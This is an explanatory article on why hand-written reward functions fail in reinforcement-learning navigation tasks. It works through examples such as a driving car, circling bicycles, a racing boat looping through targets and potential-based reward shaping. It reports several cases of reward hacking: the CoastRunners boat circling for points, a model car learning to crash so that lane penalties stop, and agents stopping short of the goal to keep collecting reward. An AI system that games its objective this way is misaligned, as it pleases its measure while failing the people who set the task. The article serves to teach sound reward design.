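# Why hand-designed reward functions fail to produce intended behaviour in continuous-control navigation tasks

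## What does a reward function have to say in a navigation task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In chess or Go, the reward follows from the rules, since a win counts for more than a loss. There are no such rules for steering a car, boat or robot from one place to another, so the engineers who train the system write a reward formula themselves. It is usually a sum of terms for progress, collisions, lane position, speed and comfort. These navigation tasks involve continuous control, which means the actions are real numbers, such as a steering angle, rather than moves from a fixed list.

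Hand-designed reward functions regularly go wrong. An agent can earn a high reward while doing something nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object to both names because they blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward function. Bad driving can also have causes other than the reward function, so an engineer has to know whether to rewrite the function or train the car differently.

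### A car on a 200 m road

In a simple navigation task, a car drives 200 m along a straight road at 10 m/s. Its controller issues a command every 0.1 s, so each time step covers 1 m and the drive takes 200 steps. The state is a complete description of the world at one step: the car's position, heading and speed, and the same facts about anything else on the road. A real car's cameras and other sensors capture only part of the state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, calls that part an observation. The action is the controller's command, a pair of numbers with one for steering and one for throttle or brake. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode is one run from the start until a termination condition is met. The designer chooses these conditions,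 which for this car are arrival, a collision or a time limit.

At every step the car receives the designed reward:

reward = metres of progress along the route − w × metres from the lane centre − 50 if the car collides

The weight w is the designer's choice, and it fixes how many metres of progress a given amount of wandering cancels out.

The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. With w = 1, a car that stays on the centre line all the way collects 200. A car that drives half a metre to one side loses 0.5 at each of the 200 steps and ends with 100. A centred car that hits something at the halfway mark collects 100, loses 50 and ends with 50. That is 150 less than the clean drive, but the collision penalty in the formula accounts for only 50 of it. The other 100 is the progress reward the car can no longer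 collect because the episode is over. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which trains many simulated drivers against each other, relies on this effect by ending the run when a driver with a high enough collision penalty crashes, as a crash would end a real drive.

Most algorithms also discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. OpenAI gives an intuitive reason (cash now is better than cash later) and a mathematical one (an endless sum of rewards may otherwise have no finite value). On the 200 m road, a lower discount factor reduces the penalty for a distant collision, as calculated from the start of the drive. With γ = 0.99, the clean drive is worth about 87 at the start instead of 200, and a collision on the last step takes off about 7 instead of 50. With γ = 0.997, the two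 figures are 151 and 27.5.

The designer's intended objective is different from all of these numbers. It might be that the car arrives promptly, hits nothing and does not frighten its passenger. Knox and colleagues add legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. Researchers often judge the finished policy by yet another number, the performance metric, such as the share of routes that the car completes. The designed reward, the performance metric and the intended objective can rank the same two drives differently.

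### What published rewards look like

The formula above is close to ones in current use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a car in the MetaDrive simulator with a reward that is the sum of four terms. The car earns reward for forward distance along the lane (weight 1.0) and for speed as a fraction of 80 km/h (weight 0.1). It loses reward for its offset from the lane centre, measured in lane widths (weight 1.0). The fourth term applies only at the end of the episode, when the car earns a reward for completing the route or loses 40 for crashing or leaving the road. The discount factor is 0.997. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the offset penalty corresponds to a w of about 0.29.

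*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It lists the papers that use each reward term. The table below shows the number of papers in each list, and one paper can appear in several rows.

| Reward term | Papers | When it applies | Purpose, according to the review |
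|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 72 | at rare events | safety |
| Speed control | 59 | at nearly every step | efficiency |
| Deviation from the lane centre | 38 | at nearly every step | safety |
| Heading alignment | 31 | at nearly every step | safety |
| Reaching the goal | 26 | at rare events | task completion |
| Steering cost | 21 | at nearly every step | comfort |
| Travel (progress towards the goal) | 14 | at nearly every step | efficiency and progress |

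The car on the 200 m road is rewarded for progress, but about four times as many papers reward speed as reward progress. On a straight road the two are equivalent, because a car that holds 10 m/s along the lane covers 1 m in every step. They differ when a car can go fast without getting anywhere. The papers follow the example more closely on termination. In 58 of them the episode ends at a collision, though in only 11 does it end when the car has stood still for too long.

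Racing rewards are structured similarly. The default reward for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives course progress a weight of 1.0. When the car races against opponents, the reward also includes a collision term with a weight of −0.5, which grows with the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) adds speed and progress, subtracts penalties for collisions and stalling, and clips the total to between −20 and 50 to keep extreme outcomes from destabilising training.

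Designers include some reward terms only because they expect the other terms to cause problems. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards progress along the lane and adds a small bonus for moving and penalties for stopping and for driving near the lane's edge. The stated aim is to suppress "degenerate policies such as stopping, excessive heading deviation, and boundary-hugging".

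Some designers multiply terms instead of adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which also uses steps of 0.1 s, multiplies progress by factors for lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. The factors lie between 0.1 and 1 (for comfort, 0.5 and 1), so poor driving reduces the reward for progress but does not make it negative. It still subtracts two penalties, one for near-misses and one for the edge of the drivable area. In a plain sum, a large enough lane penalty makes the net reward for moving forward negative, and a car can make up for bad lane-keeping with extra speed.

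### What continuous space adds

The simplest reward for the 200 m road would be 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. This is a sparse reward, which the agent receives only at rare events. It leaves little room for misunderstanding, but an untrained car will almost never collect it. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a centred car has 1.75 m to spare on each side, ignoring its own width. A steady heading error of 2 degrees takes it out of the lane in 50 m. To stay in the lane for all 200 m, the car must keep its average heading error below half a degree, which random steering does not do.

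Parking is even harder to learn from a reward given only for success. In a yard 100 m square, the positions within 1 m of the middle of a bay make up 0.03 per cent of the area. If the car must also point within 5 degrees of the right direction, fewer than one in 100,000 combinations of position and heading count as success. Each further requirement, such as a limit on speed or wheel angle, reduces that fraction. Until the agent first succeeds, every failure gets a reward of zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

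A dense reward, which arrives at nearly every step, avoids this problem if it varies with how well the agent is doing. The untrained car on the 200 m road earns 3 for covering 3 m and 4 for covering 4 m, so training has something to improve from the first episode. A constant reward at every step does not help. Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, gives the agent the same penalty for every step before it reaches the goal, so the agent learns nothing about where the goal is until it gets there by chance.

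Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trace how driving research came to depend on dense rewards. Early work rewarded forward speed and ended the episode at any infraction. This worked on empty roads but gave too little guidance when the agent had to react to other traffic, so later designs added separate rewards for speed, orientation, position and comfort. Many designers now combine sparse and dense rewards. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), for example, uses sparse terms for reaching the goal and for collisions, plus a dense progress term to guide the agent, mainly early in training.

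Continuity also limits what the designer can write down. In a small maze, the designer could assign a reward to each square by hand. A car's position, heading and speed are real numbers, so its states cannot all be listed. The designer therefore picks a few geometric quantities that sensors or a simulator can measure, typically distance, offset and speed, and writes the reward as a formula in them. That formula assigns a reward to every state, including those the designer never considered. On the 200 m road, for example, the lane term subtracts w/2 per step when a car is half a metre off centre, whether the car is weaving or giving a cyclist room.

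### What continuous time adds

The designer also has to divide continuous time into steps, and the step length affects some terms of the reward but not others. If the step on the 200 m road is halved to 0.1/2 = 0.05 s, the progress reward still adds up to 200, since it is given per metre, and the collision penalty is still 50, since a collision happens once. But a car that drives half a metre off centre is now penalised at 400 steps instead of 200, so its total lane penalty doubles from 100 to 200. With w = 1, its return falls from 100 to 0, the same as for standing still on the centre line, even though the formula hasn't changed. A designer can avoid this by setting the lane penalty per second and multiplying it by the step length. The discount factor also needs adjusting, because γ = 0.99 reaches half as far ahead in seconds when the steps are half as long.

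Slower driving has the same effect as shorter steps. At 5 m/s the drive takes 400 steps, which doubles the total penalty for any fixed offset, so the lane term implicitly penalises slow driving.

If a per-step penalty keeps accumulating, its total will eventually exceed any one-off penalty. At w = 1, a car half a metre off centre loses 0.5 per step, so after 100 steps, or 10 seconds, it has lost as much as it would for a collision. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, each simulated driver has its own randomly drawn penalties of up to 0.01 for every step of harsh braking or cornering and up to 2 for hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s. When both are at their maximum, 200 steps of harsh braking or cornering carry the same total penalty as the crash. The driver also loses its future rewards when it crashes, but this discourages crashing only if those rewards are positive.

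In *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning*, Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a model car in simulation on the track of a Portuguese robotics championship. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. Their first reward function gave a penalty at each step for distance from the lane centre and a penalty of 10 for leaving the track, which also ended the episode. It did not reward speed or progress. The car learned to crash as quickly as possible, because crashing stopped the lane penalties from accumulating. After they added a reward for speed, the car learned to get around a simplified version of the track in simulation.

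These effects make it hard to judge a reward from its formula alone. One also needs the discount factor, the termination conditions and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues looked for the formula and these three details in ten papers on autonomous driving, and found all four in only one paper. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers.

### Telling the failures apart

A car may drive badly after training because bad driving gets a higher reward than good driving under the designed function. In that case, further training will not help, and a better algorithm will only find the bad behaviour sooner.

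Learning can also get stuck even when the reward ranks the behaviours correctly. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists. Standing still on the centre line of the 200 m road is a local optimum that scores 0. An untrained agent that sets off and swerves into the kerb after 10 steps, on average 1 m off centre, gains 10 for progress but loses 10 for offset and 50 for the collision, for a total of −50. A clean drive would score 200, but the first attempts at driving all score below standing still, so an algorithm that follows small improvements is not led towards driving.

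Jaeger and colleagues used PPO to train cars in CARLA on a popular reward that adds up terms for speed, position and orientation, taken from a planner called Roach. They evaluated the cars with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The cars scored 34 when each network update used 256 samples, but only 2 when it used 1,024. On many routes the car did not drive, since a stationary car in the right place and pointing the right way still collects the position and orientation rewards. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but not to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesise that using more samples per update reduces the randomness that would otherwise help the policy move away from this behaviour.

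One can tell whether the reward or the learning process is at fault by comparing the returns that the designed reward gives to the observed and intended behaviour. If the observed behaviour has the higher return, the reward is at fault. If the intended behaviour does, the reward ranks at least this pair correctly, and the learning process failed to find the better policy. Knox and colleagues base one of their checks on such comparisons. When people agree that one drive is better than another, the better drive should have the higher return. To look for a loophole, they suggest taking a recorded drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns.

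The result depends on what we take the intended behaviour to be, as the crashing model car illustrates. Here is the same situation on the 200 m road with w = 1, first without the progress term and then with the full formula.

| Behaviour | Return without the progress term | Return with the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the whole road on the centre line | 0 | 200 |
| Drives the whole road half a metre off centre | −100 | 100 |
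| Stands still on the centre line | 0 | 0 |
| Swerves into the kerb after 10 steps | −60 | −50 |

Without the progress term, a quick crash scores −60, which is better than a half-trained car's driving at −100 but worse than perfect driving. Fernandes and colleagues explain that their car crashed because ending the episode lost less reward than failing to stay centred. That is correct for a car that cannot yet stay centred, and the crash looks like a local optimum. But the reward was also wrong, because perfect driving scores the same as standing still, so a car that learned not to crash could have settled into standing still instead. Fernandes and colleagues name the stationary car as one of the outcomes that the speed reward was meant to prevent. With the full formula, all four behaviours rank in a sensible order.

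The calculation requires somebody to produce the intended behaviour, for instance by driving the simulated car by hand. It compares only two behaviours, so even when the result is favourable, a third that nobody thought of may earn more reward than either. Discounting can also change the result. Knox and colleagues leave it out because they consider the discount part of the solution method, not the problem, when a task has a definite end. But the algorithm did use discounting in training, so anyone explaining what it did should calculate the result with and without discounting.

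Published papers seldom report enough to make the comparison. Knox and colleagues were confident that eight of the ten driving papers they studied most closely included shaping rewards, such as a reward for staying near the lane centre, which guide learning but do not themselves measure a desired outcome. Three of the eight reported returns. Most compared policies by other performance metrics, and a reader cannot tell from a collision rate alone whether the cars crashed because of the reward or in spite of it.

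A reward function can also produce the intended behaviour on the road where its designer tested it and fail on the next one. Suppose a van is parked on the 200 m road, and the car has to move 2 m sideways for 20 steps to pass it. At w = 1 the penalty is 40. If 100 m of road remain, passing the van yields 100 − 40 = 60, so the car should go round. If only 30 m remain, passing yields −10, and the car does better by stopping behind the van for good. Tests on an empty road would not reveal this, but repeating the calculation with the van in place does. Knox and colleagues suspect that the usual way of tuning rewards, by trial and error, produces such overfitting, because the designer adjusts the weights until the car behaves in one setting and then uses them in others. A policy can also fail on a new road for reasons unrelated to the reward, for example because its training images included no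 rain. In that case the intended behaviour still has the higher total reward, and the remedy is different training data.

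## How can an agent collect progress reward without arriving?

Designers add a progress term to guide the agent towards a destination it has never reached. Progress is only a means of arriving, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that a reward which treats a means as an end can lead an agent to repeat the means endlessly. How easily this happens depends on how the designer measures progress.

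Four measures of progress are common: the car's speed, the reduction in its distance to the goal, its nearness to the goal at every step, and the checkpoints it passes. To compare them on the 200 m road, we leave out the lane and collision terms. The episode ends when the car arrives or after 120 seconds (1,200 steps). The returns in the table are undiscounted.

| What earns reward | Return for driving to the goal | Behaviour that never arrives | Its return |
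|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (1 per metre driven) | 200 | Drives in circles | 1,200 |
| Distance gained on the goal (1 per metre), no penalty for distance lost | 200 | Drives in circles of radius 5 m | 382 |
| Distance gained (1 per metre), with distance lost subtracted | 200 | Stops 1 m short | 199 |
| Nearness, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, at every step | 100 | Stops 1 m short | 1,095 |
| Checkpoints every 20 m that reappear (20 each) | 200 | Circles through the first checkpoint | 760 |
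| Checkpoints every 20 m that count once (20 each) | 200 | Stops after the ninth checkpoint | 180 |

### Speed

A speed reward adds up to the distance driven, whatever the direction. *MicroRacer* (2022), a teaching environment in which students train a simulated racing car, rewards only speed, apart from a penalty when the car goes too slowly or leaves the track. Its designers kept the reward simple because they thought more elaborate ones might bias the car towards worse strategies. Maximising distance is close to the intended objective in a race, provided the track is too narrow to turn round in, but not when the car has a destination. The car then earns as much reward for driving away from the destination as for driving towards it, and stops earning reward when it arrives.

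One of the ten driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reconstructed lets a car collect progress reward without arriving. It comes from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka on urban driving in CARLA. The reward function subtracts 0.1 at every step to encourage the car to reach the goal quickly. But at 5 m/s the speed term adds 5 per step, so the car gains a net 4.9 for every step before it arrives, for up to 50 seconds. The episode also ends if the car strays more than 2 m from its route, which rules out detours.

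Designers can also build the direction into the speed term. Another of the ten rewards, which Jaritz and colleagues wrote for a racing game, counts only the part of the car's velocity that points along the lane. Driving against the lane cancels driving with it, so a lap of a small circle adds up to zero. One reward term in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) similarly rewards a small robot only for motion along the right-hand lane. A second term rewards the speed of the faster wheel, so the robot earns as much on bends as on straights. By itself, the second term would give full reward to a robot pivoting on one stationary wheel.

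A hobbyist's camera-guided robot also began by learning to circle, according to *Problem and Setup*, a project log on Hackaday. A separate controller held the robot at a fixed speed, and the learned policy only steered. The robot drove in tight circles, which the log describes as correct given the problem statement. Its builder added a small penalty that kept growing until the robot drove straight. Such a penalty discourages circling, but it also penalises a robot for following a long bend.

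### Distance gained on the goal

Suppose the designer rewards the car with 1 for every metre its straight-line distance to the goal falls, and subtracts nothing when the distance grows. The car drives in a circle of radius 5 m, with the goal outside the circle. The nearest point of the circle is 10 m closer to the goal than the farthest point. In each lap, the car gets 10 m closer to the goal and then 10 m farther away, so it earns 10. A lap is 2π × 5 = 31.4 m long and takes 3.14 seconds at 10 m/s. In 120 seconds the car completes about 38.2 laps and earns 382, compared with 200 for driving to the goal.

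A circle of any size earns reward at the same rate, about 0.32 per metre, because a lap of radius r earns 2r over 2πr metres. After 63 seconds, circling has therefore earned more than driving to the goal would. A car whose inputs include the time left can earn still more by circling for 100 seconds and then driving to the goal, for a total of 318 + 200 = 518. Driving forwards and reversing over the same stretch earns 0.5 per metre, ignoring the time it takes to change direction.

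Discounting moves the loop closer to the goal but does not remove it. With γ = 0.99, circling endlessly from the start is worth about 32, well below the 87 for driving to the goal without circling. But once the car has less than about 38 m to go, finishing the drive is worth less than the 32 it can get by circling. The car therefore does better to drive nearly all the way and circle beside the goal, which is worth about 90 measured from the start.

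The best-known case involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set an agent the task of both keeping the bicycle upright and riding it to a particular place. An agent can learn to balance from just a penalty for falling over. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent trained this way, which controlled the force on the handlebars and could lean to either side. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. The penalty gave it no incentive to ride anywhere in particular.

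Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded their bicycle-riding agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point, and that the reward function did reward this. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap earned reward for 40 to 100 m of progress. Later accounts sometimes change the story. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, for example, describes the bicycle as circling the goal.

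The fix is to subtract the distance lost. The car on the 200 m road then earns 10 on one half of its circle and loses 10 on the other, so a lap adds up to zero. If d is the distance to the goal, the car earns (d before the step − d after the step) at each step. Every intermediate distance cancels in the sum, so the return is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, whatever route the car takes. This is a simple case of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping rewards to rewards that are not changes in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

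The well-known bicycle example is weaker evidence about cars than it may seem, because both the mechanics and the reward favoured circling. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable for a bicycle. A car doesn't need to balance to drive straight. An agent that could barely balance may also have been unable to ride straight to a distant goal, so circling may have been the best it could do at that stage, even if a better policy existed.

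On a marked road, a lane penalty can make circling lose more reward than it gains. If the 5 m circle is centred on the middle of the lane, the car is on average 3.2 m off centre and loses 100 per lap at w = 1, while gaining only 10. Circling produces a net gain only if w is below 0.1. This may partly explain why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loophole of this kind in the 19 driving papers they reviewed. Their own explanation is that most designers tune rewards by trial and error, and would notice a car going round in circles. But a lane penalty does not deter a car from driving forwards and reversing along the centre line, and it cannot be applied in yards, car parks and open water, which have no lanes.

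### Nearness to the goal

A designer can instead reward the car at every step for being near the goal. If this reward is positive and arriving ends the episode, the car earns more by stopping just short of the goal. In the table, the car that stops 1 m short earns almost 1 per step for the remaining 100 seconds, while the car that arrives earns nothing more.

Making the reward negative removes the incentive to wait. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), which discusses public policy for reinforcement learning, gives the example of a reward equal to minus the squared distance to the goal. The agent now loses reward at every step, which gives it a reason to reach the goal quickly but also a reason to end the episode in any other way. On the 200 m road, driving to the goal without crashing earns a total of about −2.6 million, because the squared distance is so large in the early steps.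 Crashing after 10 steps earns about −380,000, and a collision penalty of 50 makes no noticeable difference. The model car that Fernandes and colleagues trained learned to crash for much the same reason.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* uses the formula to illustrate a different failure, in which the agent reaches the goal by going around a maze instead of through it. The formula depends only on the agent's position, so it rewards reaching the right place without doing the task. A reward based on straight-line distance can also lead an agent up to a wall and keep it there.

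Some designers have anticipated that an agent would linger near its goal. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trains an agent to find its way between street-level panoramas, and counts it as having arrived when it is within 100 m of the goal. Between 200 m and 100 m away, the agent can earn early rewards that rise from zero to the full goal reward. At 150 m, it earns half. An agent could collect far more than the goal reward by wandering in this zone, so the designers gave the early reward only once per panorama, and only when the distance to the goal was falling. They acknowledge that a longer path can still earn slightly more than a shorter one.

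### Checkpoints

Checkpoints replace a continuous measure of progress with a series of targets. If each of the ten checkpoints on the 200 m road counts only once, the car can earn at most 200 in reward, 180 of it without arriving. If the checkpoints reappear, a car that circles through the first one collects 20 every 3.14 seconds.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a loop like this in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The reward was the game's score, which players increase by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. Instead, the trained agent steered its boat to an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets each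 time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

That figure compares scores, which are weak evidence of who raced better, because human players usually want to finish and so pass up points that the boat collected. OpenAI says the score available for completing the course in the normal way was also lower than the boat's, which is a more informative comparison. The reward was therefore at fault, because it gave the intended behaviour the lower return.

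DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. A shaping reward is meant to supplement an underlying reward, but OpenAI's account mentions no underlying reward for finishing the race. The researchers used the game's own score, which was designed for people, who already know that a race has a finish. CoastRunners is therefore evidence about borrowing a convenient measure, and less directly about rewards that engineers write for a vehicle. A simulated car could do something similar if it were free to drive round the block and collect reward for the same checkpoint again, although real roads have no targets that reappear when a car hits them.

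OpenAI did not report a fix but suggested three research directions: learning from human demonstrations, having people evaluate the agent's episodes, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. Counting each target only once would have stopped this particular loop.

### Stopping halfway

If the reward counts the exact metres gained along the route and subtracts any metres lost, the agent can no longer earn anything by circling. Knox and colleagues argue that progress is still a poor measure of what a trip is worth. They consider a reward equal to the share of the route completed, so a whole trip earns 1. One car always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and does not set out on the others. Both average 0.5 per trip, or 100 if the reward is counted in metres on the 200 m road. But Knox and colleagues would rather commute with a service that cancels half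 the time than with one that always drops them off halfway.

The two cars tie because every metre earns the same reward, wherever it comes in the trip. Knox and colleagues suspect that passengers generally value a drop-off least when it is far from both the starting point and the destination. If so, a passenger might prefer staying at home, which scores 0, to being left halfway, which scores 100.

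An obvious fix is a bonus for arriving, but only two of the ten driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reconstructed include one. With a bonus of B, the car that completes half its trips averages 100 + B/2, so any positive bonus breaks the tie. But a car that always stops after 180 m earns 180, and the car that completes half its trips beats it only if B is more than 160. Which of these two cars should score higher depends on the length of the trip. Most passengers can walk the last 20 m, but stopping after 90 per cent of a 10 km journey leaves them a kilometre away.

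A bonus for reaching the goal does not necessarily fix a faulty progress term either. If the car loses no reward for moving away from the goal, circling for 100 seconds before arriving still earns 318 more than driving straight there, however large the bonus, because the car collects it in both cases. Discounting helps because circling first delays the bonus. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 60 is enough to make driving straight to the goal the best choice.

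A designer could also reward only arrival, with no reward for progress. Knox and colleagues object that this ignores the differences between the other places a trip might end. A passenger dropped off at the corner of the right street would count the same as one who never left home. The value of a drop-off point also depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a drug store for urgently needed medication loses more by being dropped off short of it than someone who wants a snack. The car is unlikely to have this information, although Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to provide it when arriving matters a great deal.

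Their argument is about progress as a measure of value, so a designer can accept it and still use progress to guide learning. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* trains some of its agents with early rewards for getting close, but reports scores that count only the rewards for reaching the goal.

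## When is a progress bonus harmless?

A designer who uses progress only to guide learning wants a bonus that speeds up training without changing which policy is best. Penalizing the agent for moving away from the goal removes the reward it could gain by circling, though not all of it when the algorithm discounts later rewards. Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged even with discounting.

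### The theorem and its proof

Call the reward without the bonus the base reward. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the base reward plus a bonus of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the algorithm uses in training. According to the theorem, every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds for any potential function, even a badly chosen one.

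One way to prove it is to add up the bonuses over an episode. With discounting, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the third γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). The positive part of each contribution cancels the negative part of the next. After T steps only two terms are left:

total bonus = γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of the state it starts in. In an endless task, the other term shrinks towards zero because γ^T does. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Ng and colleagues note that a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is therefore also nearly optimal without it.

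They also proved, conversely, that a bonus without this form can make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), explain that for any other bonus there is some environment where this happens. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what it rewards therefore has no other safe bonus.

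A designer who knows something about the task may have other options. Suppose the car on the 200 m road earns 100 for arriving, plus 0.001 for every metre it gains on the goal, and loses nothing for moving away. This bonus does not have the required form, but it does no harm here. With γ = 0.99, circling endlessly is worth about 0.03, while driving straight to the goal is worth more than 13. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that harmless bonuses of other forms exist in every non-trivial environment. Their method adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions are best. It checks this using the agent's own estimates of future reward, so in practice its protection depends on how good those estimates are.

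### The discounting trap

A common shortcut is to leave out γ and use the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as the bonus. Suppose the car drives 1 m forward in each of ten steps and then reverses for ten steps, with γ = 0.99. The forward steps are worth 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56. Reversing loses the same amount ten steps later, so the algorithm multiplies the loss by 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, which reduces it to 8.65. The car returns to its starting point with a net gain of 0.91.

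With the exact form, and minus the distance to the goal as the potential, the same detour earns 0.99²⁰ × (−200) + 200 = 36.4. That is even further from zero, but a car that stands still for twenty steps earns the same amount, because it also starts and ends in the same place. Neither car gains anything over one that sets off at once, which collects bonuses worth 200 by the time it arrives. The other two collect 36.4 in the first twenty steps and then another 0.818 × 200 = 163.6, which also adds up to 200. The choice between setting off at once and delaying therefore depends only on the base reward. If that is a discounted reward for arriving, setting off at once is best.

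Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the exact bonus into the plain change in potential and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). Leaving out the discount therefore adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the exact bonus at every step. With γ = 0.99 this is 1 per cent of the potential, which acts as a weak reward for being near the goal. This would seldom matter on a straight road, since driving on earns far more than 0.91 every twenty steps. It can matter when the car has a choice of routes, because it favours a route that gets close to the goal early over one that reaches it sooner.

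### Where the episode ends

In an endless task the term γ^T × Φ(s_T) vanishes, but most training episodes end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0 and with γ = 0.99, the agent earns 990 for taking the first exit and 109.9 for taking the second. It therefore prefers the exit with no base reward, as it would for any γ above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends fixes this, because the total bonus is then −Φ(s₀) wherever the agent finishes.

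This rule can reward crashing when potentials are negative. A car that crashes halfway along the 200 m road goes from a potential of −100 to 0, so it receives a bonus of 100 for that step. After a collision penalty of 50, it still gains 50, compared with about 2 for an ordinary step forward from the same place. Crashing is still not the best policy, because the bonuses add up to 200 whether the car crashes or arrives, and only the crash brings a penalty. The crash gives the car all at once the bonuses it would have received by driving on, but an untrained agent has not yet learned to expect those later bonuses.

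Researchers disagree about how to handle episodes that run out of time. Grześ treats the last state as terminal and sets its potential to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025) do the same in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their grid tasks the potentials were large and negative, so setting the last one to zero gave agents a large bonus for running out of time. Some agents got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

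Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the ordinary potential when time runs out. The guarantee is then only approximate, because the total bonus can be off by up to γ^T times the largest potential. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, that is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential. On the 200 m road, with a limit of 1,200 steps, the bonus is off by at most about 0.001. Without discounting, the error does not shrink as the time limit grows, so a car could stop 1 m short of the goal and keep 199 of the 200, even with lost distance subtracted.

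### Why a harmless bonus can still fail

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long an agent will take to find it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as using the potential as the agent's first estimate of future reward. The bonus therefore speeds up learning when that estimate is good and slows it when the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

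The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would collect from there. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, however, that a designer who knew this return would already have solved the task. Rough estimates can still help. In a grid where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that number as the potential. They report that this substantially reduced learning time.

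In continuous spaces the bonus can also have the wrong sign. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential either penalises some small improvements or rewards some small steps backwards. On the 200 m road, with minus the distance as the potential and γ = 0.99, a car at the start receives 2.99 for moving 1 m forward, 2 for standing still and 1.01 for reversing 1 m. The order is right, but all three bonuses are positive, so an agent that initially expects zero reward and repeats any action that exceeds its expectation may settle on reversing. If the potential is instead the number of metres covered, each 1 m step forward receives a negative bonus once the car has covered more than 99 m.

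The designer can correct some of these signs by adding a constant to the potential in every state except those where the episode ends. The constant doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can determine whether the agent learns anything. Müller and Kudenko tested this on Mountain Car, using the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably only with the original potential and one of the shifted versions. On Cart Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, shifting the potential in one direction made the agent learn faster than it did without shaping, but shifting it in the other direction left performance close to zero.

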